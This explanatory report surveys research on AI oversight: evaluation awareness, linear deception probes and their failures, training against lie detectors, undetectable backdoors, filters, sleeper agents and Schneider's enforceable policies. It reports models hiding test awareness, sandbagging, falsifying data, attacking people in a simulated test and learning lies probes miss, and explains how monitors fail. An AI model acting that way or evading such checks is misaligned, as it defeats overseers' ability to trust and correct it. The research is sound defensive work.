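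Counting how often a model says it is being tested can badly understate how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals.

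Apollo also tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the results. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51%. In one experiment, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of Astra's awareness of being evaluated and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

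OpenAI partly checked the effect of test awareness in its simulation of internal coding work. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still might.

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments for this purpose. In OpenAI's coding simulation, a judge shown a real record and a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. Realism probably helps less in tests of dangerous abilities, because a question about growing viruses looks like a test however natural the setting.

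A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on. In simulated replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

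## Do probes detect deception?

GPT-6 Astra can keep evidence of sandbagging out of its written reasoning when told to, so overseers want a sign of deception that is harder for a model to leave out. They can use probes to look for one in the model's activations, which might represent an invoice as fake even while the model calls it genuine.

Researchers hope that models have less control over their activations than over their words. Berger (2026) explains the reasoning in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*: a model may be unable to choose what it represents as true, and it may need that representation to deceive anyone. For example, an agent covering for a fake invoice has to keep track of which details are false, or its story may soon contradict itself. But researchers still debate whether a misaligned model would represent its aims in a coherent, detectable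 way, as Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

### How to build a probe

Much of the recent work starts from a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

1. Researchers take a simple factual statement and present it to the model as the model's own answer. They do this once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
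2. They record the model's activations at one chosen layer as it processes the answer. They leave out the last five tokens, so a recording might stop at "The blue whale is the". The probe then can't simply learn whether the finished sentence is true, and has to use the difference that the instruction made.
3. Each recording is a list x of thousands of numbers. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds a list of weights w that best separates the deceptive recordings from the honest ones.
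4. To score a new response, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The probe is called linear because its score is just this weighted sum. If we treat the activations as the coordinates of a point, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the point lies in that direction.

The overseer then sets an alarm threshold, as with any monitor that gives a score. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is the score that only 100 of 10,000 harmless responses exceed. Running a probe takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations.

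Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts and tested it in much richer situations. In one, a model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip and must then explain the trade to its boss. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. This was impressive because the training examples looked nothing like insider trading. But Natarajan and colleagues point out that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. A 1% false-positive rate is also still high where deception is rare.

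### Other kinds of lie

The recipe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. Its average AUROC was 69%, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 52% on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise say is true, it scored 37%, so it tended to rate honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

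In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned to react when a model departs from what its role calls for, and a spokesperson's role may call for a lie.

The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only to 72%, but choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 80%. The 80% figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. Still, the probes did specialise to some extent. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

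Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. The company with the invoice agent might build probes for concealment and forgery. But it would then have to anticipate how the agent might deceive it, and so would lose part of monitoring's advantage over rules.

Some failures come from narrow training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with an AUROC of at least 99.8% on clean data collapsed when the style of the text changed. After Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the probes averaged about 98% on styles they had not seen. The activations therefore already contained the information the probes needed, but the original probes depended too much on the style of their training examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*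 similarly found that probes relied heavily on surface features of their training data. Restricting a probe to more abstract features closed 78% of the performance gap between it and a probe with ideally chosen features in an insider-trading test, but only 25% in a sandbagging test.

Detectors seem to have more trouble with a new kind of lie than with a new style. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues built a benchmark called Liars' Bench and found that detectors failed to generalize from one type of lie to another. One possible explanation is that researchers had trained the detectors on lies written for the model, which might be represented differently inside the model from lies it produces itself.

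*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested that explanation. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings designed to get models to lie. Typically, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. They then trained Gemma 3 models to judge whether a conversation contained a lie. These detectors were whole language models, not linear probes, but they had the same difficulty applying what they had learned to new cases.

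On the types of lie used in training, average AUROC rose from 60% to 95%. On other types it stayed between 70% and 75%, barely better than asking an untrained model whether there had been a lie. Training on more types didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless against sandbagging, although training on false denials of ability in one task helped detect when models had deliberately got chess problems wrong. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like more than what the lies had in common.

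A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 98% to 99% without special training when asked whether there had been a lie. If a text monitor can do that well, a probe is most useful where the text contains no clue. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception that models don't put into words. It used a more elaborate probe that combines activations from many layers and positions. It also notes that earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors gave mixed results.

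### Who decides what counts as deception?

Confirmed cases of a misaligned model deceiving its developer are likely to be rare, but a few might be enough to train a useful probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that with one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones raised AUROC by about five percentage points for detecting both dishonesty and spam email. In the spam tests, larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, which is encouraging, though spam is a much simpler concept than deception.

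Someone still has to confirm those few cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't establish that a detector of strategic deception works, because they currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something.

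Much deceptive behaviour doesn't fit that definition. A stick insect fools predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about how an opponent will react. The invoice agent could resemble either the dog or the poker player if it falsely reports that it has verified every invoice. To find out which, its manager would have to vary the circumstances, for example by checking whether the agent still says this to someone who clearly knows it is false.

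Role-play makes it harder to label responses as deceptive. In one MASK scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether documents in a secure facility are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but surrounded it with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

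A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, the claim was a mistake rather than a lie, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

A model's chain of thought can sometimes settle whether it was being deceptive, because a written plan to deceive is strong evidence. But if researchers label only these cases as deceptive, every confirmed example is one that a monitor could have caught by reading the text. They would learn little about whether a probe catches deception that the model never writes down, which is where the probe is most needed. Deliberately training a model to deceive doesn't remove the problem, since the model may learn to give false answers automatically, without intending to deceive.

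Hopkins and colleagues ran into this difficulty. When they had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed.

The argument limits what anyone can claim about probes, but it doesn't show that probes fail. It matters less for ordinary uses, such as catching false reports about invoices. A company can check those reports against its records, and a probe that finds more of the false ones is useful whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The argument matters most for a developer that wants to use a probe that flags nothing as evidence that a model is not scheming against it.

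### Misleading without lying

Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of knowingly false statements would catch all strategic deception, on the grounds that deceiving requires saying something false. Berger disputes this, because true statements can deceive too. For example, if an agent has been paying Hartley Plumbing late and a manager asks whether it has, the agent could truthfully answer that the latest payment went out on time.

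Berger tested probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Each of the 97 test questions had an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt animals such as antelope and zebras. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer.

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
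|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Short dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Short dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Short dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Probes trained on single statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Training on short dialogues helped, perhaps because an evasive answer is easier to recognise next to the question. However, Berger fed prepared answers through the models instead of letting the models choose their own, so the experiment did not test how probes respond to a model that is trying to mislead. In a separate test, Gemma picked the misleading answer 74 times out of 97 when told to deceive without lying and given two examples.

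Probes built from honest and deceptive instructions may do better here, because they are meant to detect the intention to deceive. But their makers need examples of that intention, so they face the same labelling problem.

### When the model changes

A probe may stop working if the developer continues to train the model after validating the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that after reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, the average AUROC of deception probes outside the training domain fell to 38% across four models, though the results varied widely. The training had not used the probes, so it had not rewarded the models for evading them.

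Jayabahu shows that a probe's AUROC can fall below 50% even if the model hasn't learned to hide the truth. In a simple game, a model sees a secret number, either 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true answer and the answer the model is expected to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either one. With a rival, the two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth is one minus its AUROC for the expected answer.

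After reward training had taught a Gemma model to lie to every rival, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.6%, getting almost every answer backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 100% on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the truth, but the prompt had stated it, so the probe may have been picking up information copied from the prompt. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the failures in other studies. But the result shows that training data should include cases where the truth and the expected answer differ, which requires finding and labelling some lies.

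Refitting a probe after training can help somewhat. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that in Taufeeque and colleagues' study, a refitted probe for the trained task still separated cheating code from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. A developer can't assume that a probe validated once will stay reliable. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesizes that standard safety training can itself unintentionally hide a fault from probes.

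### Training with a lie detector

If a probe can detect lies, a developer may want to use it to train the model to stop lying. But the model may instead learn to lie in ways the probe misses.

Cundy and Gleave tested this with a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a lie. They simulated cheap reviewers who preferred the lie unless a probe flagged it, in which case a more reliable reviewer took over. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. The chance that the reviewers preferred the lie was:

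P(lie) = e^(points for lie) / (e^(points for lie) + e^(points for truth))

This gives 73% for an unflagged lie and 12% for a flagged one. The scheme therefore rewarded lies the probe didn't flag most, honesty next, and flagged lies least.

The result depended heavily on the probe's recall. When the model learned by generating its own answers and recall was below about 70%, it lied more than 85% of the time. At 95% recall, it lied only 8% of the time, probably because too few lies escaped the probe for training to pick up the pattern. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model also made the model more honest. So did training on fixed pairs of answers, which gave the model less chance to discover what the probe missed. The model then lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall.

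Cundy and Gleave worried that larger models might learn the pattern from fewer examples. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With a probe that caught 99% of the lies in the original data, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

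The trend is good news, but 14% is still high. If the probe had kept its 99% recall, at most 1% of answers could have been undetected lies, even from a model that always lied. The trained models had evidently learned to tell the kinds of lie that the probe missed, so the recall measured before training no longer reflected how well the probe worked.

The probe also needed training data that closely matched the task. When set to catch 90% of lies, a well-matched probe wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of Llama's honest answers and 43% to 67% of Qwen's. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a monitor could spot every lie in this dataset by reading the conversation, so the experiment did not test probes where they would be most useful.

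*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more direct method, which uses the probe's score as the training signal. With a fixed probe, the models soon scored well on the probe but still complied with many harmful requests. Updating the probe throughout training worked much better. On 100 MASK prompts, it raised a Qwen model's honesty score from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe. A new probe trained afterwards still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 98% to 99%.

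That last result counts against the view that developers should never train on what they use for monitoring. But the researchers tested the new probe on the same kind of instructed lies as the old one, so the result doesn't rule out other kinds of concealment. When they used the method to reduce harmful answers, the models rarely refused outright. Some produced garbled text, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a chicken recipe.

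How the probe's score is used in training may also matter. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a finding that a probe can stay largely reliable even when its score affects the model's reward, as long as training doesn't directly calculate which changes to the activations would lower the score. A developer could also keep a separate probe out of training, and Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of held-out monitoring to check whether the model has adapted.

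### What to do when a probe raises an alarm

Suppose the probe flags the invoice agent's report on an invoice, but nobody can find an error in the report. The company has to decide what to do with a score it can't explain.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a probe alone is unlikely to persuade enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model from use. This would be true even if the probe's scores were very suspicious, for example if they rose whenever the model had a fake opportunity to escape. To convince people, the evidence would have to include some behaviour that they can recognise as bad.

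This is a prediction about people, not an experimental result, but decision-makers have good reasons to doubt deception probes. A sceptical executive could point out that probes have flagged honest spokespeople and that nobody knows how to label the most important cases.

A probe can still help people find behavioural evidence. After an alarm, the company could call the supplier, compare the invoice with earlier ones, and give the agent similar invoices to see whether it misreports them. Redwood Research warns against searching too hard for such evidence, because with enough effort a tester might make any model look misaligned. Activations can also help people interpret bad behaviour after they have found it. If the agent has approved a fake invoice, a high probe score is modest evidence that the approval wasn't an honest mistake.

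Less drastic responses need less agreement. Staff who trust the probe could watch the agent more closely, and researchers could use the probe to compare ways of making the model more honest. The company could also commit in advance to a response, such as requiring a second key for any payment that the probe flags, so that staff don't have to agree on what the score means while the payment is waiting.

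## Must a hidden fault leave a trace?

Better training data might fix many of the failures of deception probes. A more basic worry is that a model could be harmful on some inputs even though no practical inspection, of its activations or anything else, could distinguish it from a harmless one. Computer scientists have proved that such models can exist, but their proofs concern deliberately planted faults, so it is less clear what they imply about faults that arise in ordinary training.

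### Undetectable backdoors

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that only particular inputs, called triggers, set off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the firm knows how to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants. The bank can test the model on a sample of ordinary applications, but triggers are so rare among these that the sample will almost certainly not include one.

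A backdoor is *undetectable* in this work if no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored model from one that the firm trained honestly by the same method. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the inspector is given.

| What the inspector has | What the proof assumes | Which models it covers |
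|---|---|---|
| The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| The model's full description and its training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Simple networks with one hidden layer of random features |

One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in grids with many dimensions, and they underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Most cryptographers would accept that one-way functions exist and that these lattice problems are hard to solve.

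In the first result, the inspector can only query the models and cannot find any input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. A company that uses a model over the internet usually has only this kind of access. The second result is more striking because the inspector can read every weight in the network. No probe or other interpretability tool could reliably find such a backdoor without also breaking the cryptography. But the hidden layer in these networks is random and never trained, unlike the hidden layers of a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

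Some researchers recommend studying ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. One method they analyse averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and large alterations make the model less accurate.

### Filters weaker than the model

An overseer who can't inspect a model might check what goes into it and what comes out. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this can fail too. In their main theorem, a filter reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. The filter's makers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter can't see inside the model and runs significantly faster than it. This speed difference is realistic because a company with a trusted filter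 as powerful as the model could use the filter's model in place of the original.

The theorem assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to solve. Under that assumption, for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. If the model and the prompt's author share a secret, even a filter slower than the model fails, as long as the filter is efficient in the sense above.

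Another theorem covers filters that check both the prompt and the answer, and may run for longer than the model. These can fail when the harm in an answer is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. However, their proof constructs the standard of harm along with the model, so it doesn't show that any particular harm people care about is undetectable by such filters.

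Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They concede that the model in their main theorem is contrived, but point out that flaws that once seemed artificial have caused real losses. In 2016, for example, an attacker exploited such a flaw to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform.

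The warning is fair, but the conclusion goes further than the theorems. They rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they don't show that filters must fail on the models companies actually use. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought also has more evidence than a prompt filter. The theorems don't affect fixed rules such as the second key.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

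*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer can remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether there is one. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves.

They illustrate it with addition, but multiplication by a fixed number is even simpler. Suppose invoices are numbered from 0 to 100, and the company buys a program f to calculate a check number for each, which should be the remainder when 7 times the invoice number is divided by 101. The program is right for at least 85% of invoice numbers, but a dishonest seller has chosen which ones it gets wrong.

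To get the check number for invoice 40, the company picks a random number u and calculates:

f(u) + f(40 − u)

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. If u is 65, then 40 − u is −25, which becomes 76. The program should return 51 for 65 and 27 for 76. These add up to 78, the right answer for 40, since 7 × 40 = 280 = 2 × 101 + 78.

Taken separately, each of the two numbers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so each has at most a 15% chance of hitting an error, wherever the seller put the errors. Both answers are therefore right at least 70% of the time. If the company repeats this 101 times with a new u each time and takes the majority answer, the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 10,000.

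The method is a procedural invariant, and the company never finds out whether the program was faulty. The method requires 202 calls to the program instead of one.

The method works because the right answer for one input can be calculated from the right answers for random others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that more elaborate versions work for three restricted classes of task, assuming that inputs are spread evenly over their range:

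- **Nearly linear tasks**, where the right answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs.
- **Nearly polynomial tasks**, where the right answer is close to a formula that can also multiply inputs together.
- **Tasks close to a Fourier-heavy function.** Any yes-or-no function of a string of bits can be written as a weighted sum of parity checks, each of which asks whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. In a Fourier-heavy function, every weight is either zero or above a set threshold. Shallow decision trees are one example.

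The security assumption is about the task, which the seller doesn't control. The supplied model only has to be accurate on average, and the buyer can check that with a random sample.

The guarantees can still be hard to obtain. For a linear task with 1,000 input variables, the basic method keeps its answers within a chosen margin of error only if the supplied model's error is at most one 20,000th of that margin on most inputs. For tasks with no structure, removing a backdoor this way takes at least as much work as training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader classes of real-world tasks have a suitable structure, so the method is far from ready to clean up a language model. Training every model before a dangerous-capability test follows the same principle, but without a proof that it works.

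### Telling two mechanisms apart

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has investigated whether some faults must leave a trace after all. Suppose the invoice agent chooses whichever actions it predicts will make the month-end accounts balance. They might balance because the agent paid every invoice correctly, or because it falsified the records. The prediction is the same in both cases, but different mechanisms produce it. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores the hope that an efficient test can always tell sufficiently different mechanisms apart.

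Its main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, choose a random number a smaller than n and check whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n:

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

Prime numbers always pass. Most other numbers soon fail. For example, 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. It is a *Carmichael number*, and it passes by coincidence. Subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560 (561 − 1). The reason is simpler for a prime, whose only prime factor is itself.

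Someone who knew only the Fermat test might treat passing it as the definition of a prime. This would rarely matter for random numbers, because Carmichael numbers are rare. It could matter a lot in a search for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. Similarly, an agent that searches for actions that make the accounts balance may settle on falsifying them, even if random actions would almost never do so.

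Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so the example doesn't refute ARC's hope. But people used the Fermat test for many years before they had a better one, and there is no obvious way to improve it automatically. The post's author knew of no clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test to separate them, but still put the chance of a general theorem strong enough for ARC's purpose at only about 20%.

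If no efficient test can tell two mechanisms apart, interpretability can't supply one. ARC suggests that developers might then have to make measurements so hard to tamper with that doing the task properly is easier. For the invoice agent, that would mean protecting the accounts from alteration instead of trying to recognise an agent that intends to alter them.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem as a game. An attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen trigger input and almost nowhere else. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which pair it received.

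An efficient defender can win if the function belongs to a class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing if the function can be any circuit of manageable size.

Decision trees are an example of a mechanism that can reveal a trigger. A tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and singling out one input takes many questions. A random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching any particular endpoint 30 questions deep. In a tree of modest size, an input that gets that far is therefore suspicious, and the defender can check how far it got without testing the tree on any other input.

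### Trained models and worst cases

In these theorems, an attacker deliberately hides the fault, but ordinary training isn't designed to hide faults. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since neural networks are already hard to reverse-engineer. But a developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, which might be enough to find the trigger.

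ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses backdoors to study deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. The paper acknowledges that its results apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds. In its game between an attacker and a defender, for instance, the attacker has to work with a random trigger, which helps the defender. A fault that arises in training need not have a random trigger, so it could be harder to spot.

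A 2024 experiment by Anthropic gave some grounds for optimism. Researchers tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. To build one probe, they recorded a model's activations on two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers yes in one and no in the other. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe's direction.

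The texts mentioned neither dates nor code, yet before the model had written anything, the probe separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same approach worked on other sleeper agents with different triggers and behaviours.

These backdoors may have been unusually easy to find. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. Anthropic found that the activations represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently, and warned that this might be because of how it had planted the backdoors. A fault that developed without anyone planting it could leave a much fainter trace. Deception probes also have difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of lie, which is another reason for caution.

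A newer result also favours defenders in some cases. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels on training examples. Training a model to recognise triggers is a way of learning the rule that defines them, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

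Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was learnable, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule was designed to be unlearnable, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

This result doesn't cover the undetectable backdoors of 2022, because their makers don't rely on labels to plant them. The defender also needs representative examples of triggers, and a company that has never caught its agent misbehaving has none. In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to generate examples from the backdoored model. This worked for simple triggers but mostly failed when the trigger combined ten pieces of text. Kaneko also had to tell the tool which harmful output to look for.

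## Which harms can be ruled out by a rule?

The bank's second-key rule holds even if the invoice agent has a backdoor that no inspector can find. But the rule covers only payments to new payees, and the company also wants the agent to catch inflated invoices, keep salaries confidential and give sound advice about suppliers. Computer scientists have worked out which of these goals a fixed rule can guarantee.

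### Schneider's theorem

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program one step at a time and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way, as does the gateway that checks the invoice agent's payments. Such a mechanism can base its decision on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

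If we call everything the program does from start to finish a run, such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone, and not on what happens in other runs.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If a partial run t is unacceptable, so is every run that begins with t.
3. Every violation shows at a definite point. If a run s is unacceptable, then for some finite number i, its first i steps are already unacceptable.

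Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens.

Suppose the agent needs the payroll file to reconcile the month's bank statement, and the company forbids any message from leaving after the agent has read that file. Schneider gives almost the same rule as an example and enforces it using a machine with only two states.

| Current state | Agent reads the file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
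|---|---|---|---|
| File not read | Allow, and switch to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the agent | Allow |

If the agent emails a supplier, reads the payroll file, looks up a purchase order and then tries to email another supplier, the machine allows the first three steps and stops the agent at the fourth. It only has to record whether the agent has read the file. It doesn't check what the emails contain, so it stops the second one even if it is a harmless note about a delivery.

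The machine also needs a complete list of what counts as sending. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the rule has to cover them all. For example, a bank transfer may carry a reference that the payee can read.

### Leaks and unfinished work

The company really wants outsiders to learn nothing about salaries, and this requirement fails the first condition. Suppose the agent tells a supplier that a payment will go out on Friday. The message leaks something about the payroll file if a different file would have led the agent to name another day, and otherwise it leaks nothing. The log is the same either way, so nobody can tell whether the message leaked anything without comparing this run with others.

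A stricter rule can still prevent the leak. The two-state machine does this for messages by blocking harmless ones too, and CaMeL's labels involve a similar trade-off. A detector can also try to spot leaks directly, because it doesn't have to be right every time. An AI monitor might flag the agent's odd payment dates, for example, but it wouldn't be guaranteed to catch every leak.

The company also wants the agent to settle every disputed invoice eventually. If a dispute is still open in March, the agent could settle it in April, so there is never a point at which the agent has broken the rule. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A mechanism can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

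A deadline sets a definite point of failure, but the gateway still can't enforce it. If the agent has to pay suppliers within 30 days, the gateway can detect a late payment on day 31, but stopping the agent won't pay the supplier or extend the deadline. Schneider points out that, for this reason, a mechanism that can only stop a program can't enforce every safety property. The company would need something that acts in the agent's place, such as a simple program that pays any approved invoice on day 29.

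The theorem does not cover tools that analyse a program before it runs, because they can consider all possible runs. This lets CaMeLoT require a plan to resolve every disputed invoice or pass it to a person. CaMeLoT can establish that the plan always reaches one of these steps, but not that the agent will resolve the dispute sensibly.

### Harms without a forbidden step

Rules that restrict an agent's actions can't prevent harm from omissions, such as sandbagging, because an agent that never starts work breaks none of them.

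An agent can also do harm through a series of permitted steps. Suppose a manager has to approve payments above £10,000, and the agent splits a payment of £15,000 into two of £7,500. A rule can prevent this without contradicting Schneider's theorem, because the gateway can keep a running total for each supplier and stop the payment that takes it over the limit. But someone has to anticipate the trick, and the total has to include payments made by every route to the bank. If two agents use separate gateways, each can pay the supplier £7,500 and neither gateway's total will exceed the limit.

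Bad advice is hard to rule out for another reason. Schneider's machines need a test that a computer can run at each step and that always gives an answer, and nobody knows how to write one for bad advice. This is true even though "Never give bad advice" looks like a safety property, since an agent that advises a manager to renew a poor contract does so at a definite point in a single run. The company could have an AI model judge the advice, but it would then be relying on a detector.

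### Judging research

Research has the same problem, which matters for AI safety because developers may want AI models to do much of the safety research. Research can be bad simply because the researcher chose an unpromising project. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can at least recognise the better of two proposals for safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident. Even for these, they estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

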